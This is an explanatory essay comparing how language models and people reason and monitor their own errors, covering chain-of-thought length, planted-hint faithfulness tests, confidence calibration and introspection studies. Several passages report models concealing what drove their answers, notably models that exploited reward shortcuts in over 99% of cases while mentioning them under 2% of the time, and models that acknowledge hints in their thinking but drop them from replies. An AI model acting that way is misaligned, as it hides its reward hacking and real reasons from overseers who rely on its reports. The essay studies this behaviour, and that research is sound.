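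The match largely disappeared in a test with made-up words. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with Italian speakers. In one, they saw a real word, such as "alcolismo", and chose which of two invented words, such as "enfi" and "mavinchi", seemed closer in meaning. In the other, they matched an invented word to one of two real ones. The researchers compared their response times with chain lengths from R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, using two versions of the instructions. Of the eight correlations, which ranged from −0.10 to 0.28, only the highest was statistically significant. Eight independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34).

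Each experiment had only 50 problems, so it could have missed a weak relationship. It is also plausible that the match fails here, because people judge invented words partly by familiar fragments, whereas a model receives tokens that may not line up with those fragments. The model may therefore not face the difficulty that an Italian speaker does. On sums, by contrast, the steps that take people time are mostly the ones the model writes down.

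### Persistence on the same problem

A correlation across problems also does not show what happens within each one. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed three of the tasks and separated successful attempts from failed ones.

On the ARC puzzles, both people and models spent longer on harder puzzles. Among people who attempted the same puzzle, however, those who solved it took about 27% longer than those who failed, whereas models wrote longer chains of reasoning when they failed. Everyday judgements showed the same pattern, although the human difference there could be due to chance. In the ordering task, the models' pattern depended on the method of analysis, and each model made only five to eight mistakes.

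People who fail a puzzle often seem to give up early. The quickest quarter of failed attempts involved a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Giving up can be sensible when more thought is unlikely to help. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) found, across more than 12 million games, that players thought longer in positions where further thought was more beneficial, and that this tendency was greater among stronger players.

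The models always picked the most probable next token, which can trap a model in a loop, and this may partly explain their long failures. Wang found more repeated phrases in failed chains on the ordering task. When Arthur added randomness and averaged 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B, the model's correlation with human times rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Wang's data also contain only one attempt per model on each puzzle, so the comparison is between one model's failure and another model's success. The data still show that two systems can find the same problems hard but respond to them differently.

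### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a well-known paper from June 2025, researchers at Apple tested models including R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four kinds of puzzle that could be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work.

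Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, and sometimes better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but every model failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, reasoning models began writing shorter chains of reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method didn't prevent the failure.

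Alex Lawsen replied in a short paper written partly by Claude, which Lawsen later described as something of a joke, though it made some serious points. Listing every move for a large tower can take more tokens than a model's output limit allows, and model outputs sometimes included this as the reason for stopping. When prompted instead for a program that prints the moves, models could write one for 15 disks. Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles, those with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three, also have no solution.

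The point about impossible puzzles is correct, but the point about length explains only part of the failure. If each move takes about ten tokens, a tower of 13 disks needs roughly 82,000 tokens, more than the models' limit of 64,000. But the models were already failing at ten disks, which need only about 10,000. Claude could also complete a tower that takes 31 moves, yet it failed a solvable river crossing that takes 11. Difficulty evidently depends on more than the number of moves, and a model may have seen far more examples of one puzzle than of the other.

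Another critic, quoted in Conffab's *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2026), doubts that puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi are useful examples. These puzzles mostly test whether a solver can follow a known procedure hundreds of times without a mistake. Apple did not test people, many of whom would also give up on a puzzle with 1,023 moves. It could be reasonable for a model to write less as a task becomes hopeless, but the models usually still gave a wrong answer when they could have said they were stuck.

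Later systems have overcome the specific limit. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They split the task into single moves and had several runs of a language model vote on each one. This shows that models can carry out the procedure if someone organises the work, but it doesn't show that one chain of thought can be a million steps long. The proofs that models produced in 2026 are better evidence against a general collapse on hard problems, since finding them took much more than repeating a procedure. However, the proofs don't show whether a current model still writes less as a puzzle grows.

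Even on problems they can solve, models may divide their effort oddly. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports a test which assumes that if one problem takes 200 tokens and an unrelated one takes 300, doing both should take about 500. Models often departed from this pattern. Training a small model to follow it more closely reduced the departures by 40.5% and improved accuracy on all six benchmarks tested, so the original amounts of thinking were probably not the best ones. *Performative Thinking?*, a study of transformers trained from scratch, calls the link between reasoning length and problem complexity "brittle".

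### Planting a hint

Length alone can't show whether the written steps produced the answer. Researchers often study this by planting a hint and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. They keep the cases in which the model changed its answer to A.
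4. They count how many of those chains mention that the hint played a part.

If a hint that a professor favors answer A changes 30 answers, and nine of the chains of thought mention the hint, the rate of acknowledgment is 30%. The other 21 typically present an argument for A as if the professor's opinion had played no role.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that the written reasoning of ordinary models could leave out things that had influenced their answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models in 2025. When the models used a hint in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where an unintended shortcut earned the reward. The models learned to take the shortcut in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

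Some later figures are much higher. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, cites a 2026 test of 12 reasoning models by Yüksel and colleagues. The models acknowledged a planted influence 87.5% of the time in their thinking but only 28.6% of the time in their replies to the user. Because the models and hints differ from Anthropic's, the higher figure doesn't prove that chains of thought have become more faithful. But the gap between the two rates shows that a model may mention an influence in its chain of thought and then leave it out of its reply, so it matters which text one reads.

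A hint test detects when a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. Reasoning that omits the professor's hint may still contain steps that affected the answer, much as a juror swayed by a defendant's appearance may also have weighed the evidence. To find out whether the steps matter, researchers have to change them and see whether the answer changes.

### Cutting and changing the steps

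In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's chains of thought short at various points and asked it to answer from what remained. They also inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the steps, the model probably didn't need them. Removing the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on some multiple-choice science questions.

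This fits He and colleagues' finding that reasoning models did far worse on mathematics problems once their chains of thought were erased, because a long calculation depends more on written results than recalling a fact does.

Many steps in a model's written reasoning appear to do little. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which removing half of the steps barely reduced a model's performance. But a step can be useful without changing the answer. Someone who works out that the ball costs 5 cents and then adds the two prices to check will give the same answer with or without the check, because it found nothing wrong.

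Models also keep writing after they have settled on an answer. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* used probes, small programs that predict a model's answer from its internal activity. The probes could often identify the final answer well before the chain of reasoning ended, especially on easier questions. Stopping the model at that point saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. In these cases, the last part of the chain worked more like a justification of a decision already made than like deliberation.

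Jeripity Venkata looked for the same thing by comparing the reasoning behind opposite answers. Eight models answered factual questions, each paired with a document that gave a false answer. In 71 cases, a model accepted the document's answer under one set of instructions and rejected it under another. One question was about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer whom the document called a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the same facts about Seki's comets and guitar teaching both times, then reached opposite conclusions.

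The reasoning behind opposite answers had an average similarity of 0.78, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Pairs with the same answer averaged 0.82, and unrelated pairs averaged 0.14. Jeripity Venkata took this as a sign that the reasoning is mostly a display of knowledge. But before comparing the texts, the researcher removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which may be where a model gives its reason for trusting one source over the other. Measures of this kind also tend to give high similarity scores to texts that differ only by the word "not". The experiment shows that most of the text doesn't depend on the decision, as one would expect if a single sentence determined the decision.

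Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* that the content of a chain of thought affected the answer, but that models did not report the influence. A step can therefore help produce an answer that the model then explains in some other way.

### Meaningless steps and skipped thinking

Replacing a model's written steps with nonsense tests whether they help because of what they mean. In 2024 Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers to write a row of dots before answering. The dots helped on certain problems because each one gave the model another pass to do calculations in parallel. But the models needed special training to use the dots, and a proof by He and colleagues shows that filler can't replace real steps when a task requires enough calculations done in sequence.

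In a more surprising 2025 experiment, Kaya Stechly and colleagues, who work with Kambhampati, trained transformers to solve mazes by writing out the steps of a search program before giving the route. They trained some of the models on steps swapped between mazes, so these models learned to write steps unrelated to the maze they were solving. These models solved about as many mazes as those trained on the correct steps, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

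The written steps in those models can't have been a meaningful search for the route. But the models were small and had learned only to solve mazes, and a network may be able to find many of the routes without written steps. The experiment shows that a model can perform well even when its chain of thought doesn't make sense. It doesn't show that this is usual, and Lanham's and He's results suggest that it isn't usual for long calculations.

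*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tested what happens when a reasoning model skips its chain of thought and writes the solution directly. The tests included two sets of mathematical theorems, for which a program can check each proof. The researchers compared several attempts without thinking to one attempt with thinking.

| Theorems | Proved with thinking, one attempt | Tokens used | Proved without thinking, several attempts | Tokens used |
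|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F | 34.8% | 743,956 | 36.4% | 190,349 |
| ProofNet | 5.5% | 604,507 | 6.9% | 145,921 |

Without thinking, the model proved slightly more theorems with about a quarter of the tokens. This is a good result for anyone who has a proof checker, but it doesn't show that thinking is useless. A theorem counted as proved if any one of several attempts was correct, and without a checker the user would have to work out which attempt to trust. The model also still wrote a complete proof each time and skipped only the exploration beforehand, so this was not a direct answer like "5 cents".

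### The reasons people give

Kahneman thought that people mostly can't report accurately what led to their own answers, and that the reasons they give are largely a story made up afterwards. If he was right, an unfaithful chain of thought doesn't prove that a model isn't really reasoning, though critics often treat it as proof.

Much of the evidence comes from a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one experiment, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of people chose the rightmost pair and 12% the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether it might have affected their choice, almost everyone denied it.

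Nisbett and Wilson also discussed a 1931 experiment that closely resembles the tests with planted hints. Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually brushed against a cord, setting it swinging, and many of them found the solution within a minute. Yet fewer than a third mentioned the hint when Maier asked how they had thought of the solution, even after persistent questioning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 mentioned their hints about as often, although the tasks are too different for the exact rates to mean much.

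Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour using general beliefs about what influences people. Their evidence was that observers who had only heard about an experiment often guessed the reasons its participants gave. A language model could produce plausible reasons in a similar way, since it has learned from vast amounts of text in which people explain themselves.

But a chain of thought comes before the answer, whereas the shoppers explained a choice they had already made. A closer human equivalent is thinking aloud. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report fairly accurately what is in their working memory while they solve a problem, but are less accurate when they explain themselves later. The gap that Yüksel and colleagues found between a model's thinking and its final reply looks similar to this difference. Comparing a model's chain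 of thought with people's later explanations is therefore an unfair way to judge whether the model is as good or bad as people at knowing how it reasons.

If both people and models make up reasons, unfaithful explanations can't show that models don't deliberate, because the same argument would apply to people. They don't show that people and models are alike either, since each could give inaccurate explanations for different reasons. Deliberation depends more on the answer needing the steps than on the steps mentioning every influence. Someone who works out 17 × 24 as 340 + 68 needs those numbers to reach 408, even if they can't say why they split the problem that way. The shoppers' choice of stockings didn't depend on their remarks about quality. By this standard, models deliberate on some problems and only appear to on others.

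Anyone who relies on an explanation has to check it, whether it comes from a person or a model. A model's explanation is easier to test in one respect, because a researcher can delete a step, run the model again from the same point and see whether the answer changes. Researchers can't make a person forget one consideration and decide again.

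## Whether language models can tell when they are wrong

A model's written steps can produce its answer without indicating whether the answer is right. People judge whether their own answers are right through metacognitive monitoring. A language model's confidence also gives some indication of when it is wrong. Researchers disagree about whether that confidence reflects something about the particular model or only which questions are hard for any model.

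### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Suppose a model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question. Researchers can estimate how confident it is in three ways:

- They can look up the probability that the model gave to the token "B", if the developer makes it available.
- They can ask the model how sure it is, and it may write "90%".
- They can offer it a choice, such as withdrawing the answer or passing the question to someone else.

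Servajean and Servajean point out that token probabilities and stated confidence can differ. A token probability measures how likely the wording is, not whether a claim is true, so a model might split its probability between "5 cents" and "$0.05" even though they are the same answer. A stated percentage is text the model writes, so it depends on how people usually express confidence and on which replies training rewarded. In one of Servajean and Servajean's tests, a Mistral model almost always used just two points of a five-point scale.

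Choices depend on habits as well as confidence. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Christopher Ackerman (2025) found that some models rarely passed a question to a teammate, even one who had made no mistakes. (Rakefet Ackerman, who proposed the diminishing criterion model of human thinking, is a different researcher.)

### Early optimism and later doubts

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that their large models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. They also trained models to estimate, before trying a question, whether they could answer it. A year later, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that when chat models stated their confidence in words, it could be better calibrated than their token probabilities.

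Later results were less encouraging. According to Moran and Whiting's *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), Miao Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that models from several developers gave confidence ratings that were too high, whatever the prompt. These ratings were also a poor guide to which individual answers were right.

Asking models about something other than confidence may predict their errors better. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models do 38 tasks and then rate, from 1 to 10, their confidence and six other qualities, including how much effort the task took, how able they were to do it and how pleasant it was. Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did, while pleasantness was almost useless. The effort ratings were also less optimistic than the confidence ratings. Effort worked best on tasks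 that needed reasoning, while ability and confidence worked best on recalling facts.

On the standard tasks, using the best rating instead of confidence raised the type 2 AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a better rating than a wrong one, by about 8 to 10 percentage points. The gain is partly due to selection, since the best of several ratings will often beat any one of them by luck. But effort also added information when the researchers combined it with confidence, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

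The models rated their effort after answering, when they could still read the answer. A high rating might therefore reflect the answer's length or complexity, which another reader could also see. Bhattacharyya and colleagues leave open whether the ratings involve any introspection.

### How much of the available information models use

An overconfident model can still be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean measured this ability, called metacognitive sensitivity, in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. After each judgement, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each task used at least 10,000 sentences.

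The M-ratio, which corrects sensitivity for skill at the task, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. All three models' confidence ratings were therefore informative, but they did not reflect all the information behind the answers.

Correcting for skill reversed one comparison. As measured by type 2 AUROC, DeepSeek's confidence separated right from wrong answers better on the positive-or-negative task than Mistral's did on the speech-or-writing task. But DeepSeek had the lower M-ratio, which corrects for skill. DeepSeek's AUROC was higher because its task was easier for it, not because its self-monitoring was better.

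A second experiment tested whether the models changed their decisions when one kind of mistake was costly. Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk and measured how their decision criterion, c, moved:

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

A c of 0 means the model favours neither answer. With c at 0, a model with a d′ of 2 that has to spot sentences with a missing "the" catches 84% of them and raises a false alarm on 16% of the others. If false alarms start to do more harm and c rises to 0.6, it catches 66% and raises a false alarm on 5%.

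GPT-5 shifted like this in all three tasks, with c below −0.6 when one answer was risky and above 0.6 when the other was. The other two models moved in the right direction in most comparisons.

When the models avoided risky answers, they were probably giving up mainly the ones they doubted more. Switching some risky answers at random would have made them worse at telling the two kinds of sentence apart, but d′, which measures that ability, showed no clear change in 23 of 27 comparisons. Servajean and Servajean make no claim about whether this is genuine self-monitoring or an imitation of cautious people.

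### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested 20 models on a wider range of problems. After each answer in five of the six sets of tasks, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. Cacioli's main measure is the difference between two rates:

difference = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

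If a model withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, its score is the difference, 30 percentage points. A model that keeps all its answers or withdraws all of them scores 0.

| Model | Rank by accuracy | Difference in withdrawals (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 39.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 31.6 |
| Qwen 80B Instruct | 12 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 27.9 |
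| GLM-5 | 1 | 14.6 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 4 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | −1.0 |

Eight models withdrew wrong answers noticeably more often than right ones. Five others, including four Gemini models, kept nearly all of their answers. On six especially misleading questions, 17 of the 20 models gave only wrong answers, and they kept and bet on every one.

In Cacioli's study, the correlation between models' accuracy and self-monitoring was 0.16, which suggests that accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model picks out its mistakes. Cacioli describes the two rankings as largely inverted, but inverted rankings would produce a strongly negative correlation.

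Even the individual scores are uncertain, because accurate models give few wrong answers to withdraw. In the set of number comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 86 of 88 questions right. Its difference of 93 points there means it withdrew both wrong answers. If the five sets count equally, those two answers account for almost half of its leading average.

In the sixth set, models first chose whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline. A correct answer earned full credit without a hint and half credit with one, while declining earned a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered 98.6% of the questions directly, which Cacioli interprets as monitoring without regulation. But because a hint halves the credit for a correct answer, a model should ask for one only if its chance of answering correctly alone is below 50%. Sonnet 4.6 earned 91% of the possible credit, so its policy was close to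 the best one. The small Gemma 1B failed more clearly, earning 11.5% when declining every question would have earned 25%.

### Delegating questions and guessing one's own answers

Christopher Ackerman designed two games in which a model has to act on its confidence without reporting it. Researchers use similar tests with animals, which can't describe their own uncertainty.

In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on earlier questions. For each new question, it then decides whether to answer or let the teammate answer. The goal is the highest team score. Ackerman had already tested the models on the same questions, so he could check whether they delegated the ones they tended to get wrong.

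A model might delegate questions just because they look difficult, so Ackerman controlled for features such as topic and length. Many models were still more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong, but the remaining correlation was never above 0.3. Delegation correlated more strongly with how evenly a model had spread its token probabilities over the options, at almost 0.5 for the best model. Newer models did better on both measures.

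The models also relied on misleading signs of difficulty. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above the better player's solo score, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman told the model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. To avoid repeating itself, the model has to work out what it would have said.

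Models sometimes change their answers for no reason, so Ackerman compared the game with a neutral version in which the earlier answer had merely been lost. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game, its score is (60 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20) = 0.5. The highest score for any model was about 0.5.

A model could also get a high score by choosing an option at random or picking one it thought implausible. Models that did well in the game were too accurate to have been guessing at random, and many tended to switch to their second choice from the original test. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed all of Ackerman's checks on both sets of questions. Even so, models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain at first. A model that could predict its own answers perfectly should find it easiest to avoid the ones it is sure to give, so the models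 were not simply predicting their original answer and avoiding it.

### When thinking longer makes self-assessment worse

In Cacioli's results, two models judged their answers poorly despite using a long chain of thought. Qwen 80B Instruct was good at withdrawing its wrong answers, but the thinking version of the same model kept almost all of its answers and scored 1.5 points. DeepSeek R1 got every question right in four of the sets but withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers. DeepSeek V3.2, tested without extended reasoning, kept 97.8% of its answers in the set that focused on confidence.

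Cacioli suggests that R1's reasoning raised so many doubts that the model withdrew its answers as a general precaution. R1 may also have misunderstood the question about withdrawing, since Cacioli tested each model on each item only once and in one format. These versions differ in both their training and how long they reason, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

Ackerman also found that models did worse in thinking mode, at least when he compared their decisions to delegate with their token probabilities. By the time a thinking model writes its answer, it usually gives almost all the probability to one option. Such small variation in the probabilities makes a correlation hard to detect, so the worse result doesn't show that the model had no useful signal earlier.

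*Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes work showing that reasoning models can invent facts with high confidence and then reinforce the error when they reflect on it. This may happen because a model's written reasoning becomes part of its input, so when the model judges its answer, the input already contains an argument for that answer.

By contrast, two 2025 studies, one by Podolak and Verma and one by Yoon and colleagues, found that reasoning models gave more accurate confidence ratings after reasoning for longer. This makes sense if the model uses the extra time to solve the problem or check the solution. Longer reasoning can therefore improve self-assessment when it produces new evidence and harm it when it only produces more reasons for the same answer.

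### Self-knowledge or a sense of what is hard

A model that gives lower confidence on the questions it gets wrong may be detecting which questions are hard, without using any information about itself. Suppose two models take the same test, and both give low confidence on the same 30 obscure questions and get more of them wrong than the other questions. Each model's ratings would then predict the other model's mistakes as well as its own.

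*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns that lowering confidence on questions that look difficult can make a model more reliable without reflecting any self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) compares this with a long dispute over why monkeys and other animals sometimes avoid difficult trials. Critics argued that the animals might be responding to the stimulus rather than to their own uncertainty. Researchers needed evidence from brain activity as well as behaviour to make progress.

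Moran and Whiting tested the idea with 20 models and six sets of questions on general knowledge, academic subjects, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Before each question, they had the model predict, yes or no, whether it could answer correctly. They then compared the models in pairs. If the predictions reflect the models' abilities, Claude should do better than Gemini more often than the reverse on questions that Claude predicts it can answer and Gemini predicts it can't.

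They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the more confident model always does better, 0 if confidence makes no difference and −1 if the more confident model always does worse. The average was 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics problems. Even these small values could come from some models being both more confident and more accurate overall. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on all but one set.

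The exception was another set of mathematics problems, with an average τ of 0.072. On these problems, the reasoning models often worked out the solution when asked only whether they could. Their confidence was informative because they had already tried to find the answer. A student who solves an equation before saying "yes, I can do that" is also reliable, but needs no special insight into their own abilities to say so.

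Moran and Whiting also asked one or two models per set the same question 20 times and compared each model's average answer with the average judgement of all the models. The table shows how well each average predicted whether the model would be right, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Questions | Model | The model's own judgement | All models' average judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
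| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |

The group did better in every row but one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging many judgements cancels out individual errors. A panel of doctors might predict a patient's recovery better than the patient can, even if the patient knows things the doctors don't. The comparisons between pairs of models are more convincing because neither side benefits from averaging.

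On three of the six sets, a very simple program also predicted a model's success better than the model's own yes or no did. The program counted features of the reasoning that the model wrote about its confidence, such as its length and words like "maybe", "wait" and "stuck". It had the advantage of learning from answers already marked right or wrong, but the result still suggests that the text contained signs of trouble that the model's final judgement didn't reflect.

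Moran and Whiting found no significant self-knowledge of this kind in any subject. Their test could miss a weak form, since yes-or-no answers hide small differences in confidence. The models also tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, which left few differences between them for self-knowledge to predict. The results are strong evidence against trusting a model's stated confidence as a guide to its particular strengths, but they don't rule out internal information that the model fails to express.

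### Evidence that models know something about themselves

The results of Ackerman's Delegate Game don't contradict this conclusion, because they are compatible with a sense of difficulty that all the models share. His models' choices reflected their past mistakes even after he removed the effect of visible difficulty and, for some models, the effect of how many educated people the model thought would know the answer. But his controls didn't account for questions that are easy for people and hard for most language models, or the other way around.

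Felix Binder and colleagues made the comparison more directly in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict how it would behave in imagined situations, such as what the second letter of its reply would be. They then trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour, using the same information. The first model predicted itself better than the second model did, which suggests that it had some information about itself that was missing from the training examples. It had this advantage only for fairly simple behaviour.

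Binder's finding doesn't conflict with Moran and Whiting's, because predicting an answer is different from knowing whether it is right. A person may predict that they will answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem without knowing that it is wrong. Binder's models had also been specially trained to predict their own answers, while Moran and Whiting tested models as developers had released them.

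In 2025 Jack Lindsey at Anthropic studied whether Claude models could notice changes inside themselves. Lindsey found the pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, then added that pattern while the model was doing something unrelated. Lindsey then asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best models sometimes said yes and named the concept before the added activity had affected any text they could read. Even under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 did this only about 20% of the time.

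This is some of the best evidence for introspection, because the information came from inside the model and not from the question. But noticing an artificial disturbance is very different from noticing an arithmetic mistake. A mistake doesn't add a foreign pattern to the model's activity, and the activity behind a wrong answer may look much like that behind a right one.

Researchers also disagree about how to interpret this kind of work. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) concludes from several studies, including Kadavath's, Binder's and Lindsey's, that models have genuine access to their own states. This conclusion treats different abilities as evidence for one another. For instance, a model can be well calibrated without introspection if it can judge difficulty from the question.

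*Can LLMs Introspect?* raises a similar problem with an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, in which models learned to report patterns in their own internal activity. A model might be able to predict the pattern from the text it was reading, since the text caused the activity. To demonstrate introspection, researchers must show that the model identifies the pattern better than someone who knows only the input.

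### What models learn when trained to predict their accuracy

If models are poor at judging their own answers by default, developers could train them to do it better. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to do this on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.73 on topics outside the training questions. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the researchers asked the untrained models for a number but read the trained models' confidence from their internal activity.

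Yax and colleagues then looked at what the models had learned to track. One possibility was accuracy, measured as the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Another was consistency, or how strongly the model favours any one option, whether or not it is correct. If there are M options and H is the entropy of their probabilities, the formula is:

consistency = 1 − H ÷ log M

If a model gives a probability of 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is about 0.88. But if the favoured option is wrong, its accuracy is only 0.01.

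On arithmetic questions, which closely resembled the training questions, confidence correlated strongly with accuracy. For one Qwen model, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions about new topics, the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model was therefore highly confident on many questions where it consistently chose a wrong answer.

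The researchers call consistency tracking first-person metacognition, because the model uses a property of its own answers. They compare accuracy tracking to the third-person knowledge of an observer who has seen the model do well on some subjects and badly on others. The first-person signal appeared earlier in training and worked on unfamiliar subjects, while the third-person signal worked only on questions similar to those used in training. The researchers still found consistency tracking when they read confidence from the middle of the network, before the final layers had produced an answer.

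This is some evidence that models can learn to use information about themselves. It doesn't settle the dispute with Moran and Whiting, because other models may be consistent on the same questions. A stronger test would check whether a model's confidence predicts its own consistency better than it predicts another model's.

The study also suggests that a false belief a model has learned firmly can produce the same internal signal as a true one, so checking for hesitation won't expose it. People have a similar problem. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian, who found that people's confidence in what they saw followed the consistency of their judgments more closely than the accuracy. Someone who always thinks of 10 cents immediately, and considers no other answer, has little reason to suspect that it is wrong.

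### Noticing a conflict and leaving it out

People sometimes give a wrong answer despite sensing a problem with it. For example, those who answer "two" to the question about Moses and the Ark are less confident than usual. Researchers have found something similar in language models when a document contradicts what the model has learned.

*Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models. The researchers chose questions that all five could usually answer correctly, then added a passage supporting a wrong answer. The models had to answer and justify their choice in a few sentences.

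Only about a third of the justifications mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open models mentioned it considerably more often in their chains of thought than in their justifications, so they sometimes described the conflict and then left it out of the justification. Claude mentioned it more often in its justifications.

Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer. This doesn't prove that mentioning it helped, since a model with a stronger grasp of the subject might be more likely to do both. Sometimes a model, most often Gemini or Qwen, pointed out the conflict and adopted the wrong answer anyway. Luo and colleagues also tried realistic requests, such as drafting a leaflet from a document that contained a false claim. Models flagged almost all the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which readers would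 also be least likely to catch.

A model's internal activity may also reflect a conflict that its output doesn't mention. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, gave models several texts that disagreed with one another. They trained probes on the models' internal activity to distinguish conflicting texts from consistent ones. In a small Llama model, the probes scored above 0.85 (chance is 0.5) in the middle and later layers for most kinds of conflict.

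Yet the models' summaries relied too heavily on whichever text came first. When about three texts described different people or things with the same name, the first accounted for 69% of the Llama model's summary by the researchers' measure, compared with about a third in an even split. Adjusting the model's internal activity reduced this bias and raised its accuracy on questions with conflicting dates from 19.5% to 38.7%. The probes show that information about the conflict was present, but not that the model used it to form anything like a doubt.

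Some of these cases look like monitoring without control. But the conflicts are between learned knowledge and a supplied text, or between several texts, whereas in the bat-and-ball problem an intuitive lure conflicts with a logical answer. The Moses question is a closer comparison because its wording also contradicts something the person knows. However, a model that follows a document may be doing what the user wants, while someone who asks the Moses question isn't offering evidence that Moses built the Ark.

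The measurements also differ, because Luo and colleagues counted explicit mentions of a conflict rather than drops in confidence. To run the human test on a model that still gives the lure, researchers could compare the probability it assigns to "10 cents" on the standard bat-and-ball problem and on the easier version, where 10 cents is correct. A lower probability on the standard problem would be the model's equivalent of the doubt people feel when they give the lure.

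## Whether language models decide when to think longer

In January 2020, Lex Fridman asked Kahneman on his podcast whether neural networks could rely on people for System 2 tasks. Kahneman thought that a machine good enough to help people would soon stop needing them, as had happened in chess. But if some problems remained that only people could solve, the machine would have to recognise that it was in a "problematic situation" and call a human. He said this "cannot be easy without understanding". Fridman agreed, saying that a machine would almost have to be smart enough to solve such problems to recognise them.

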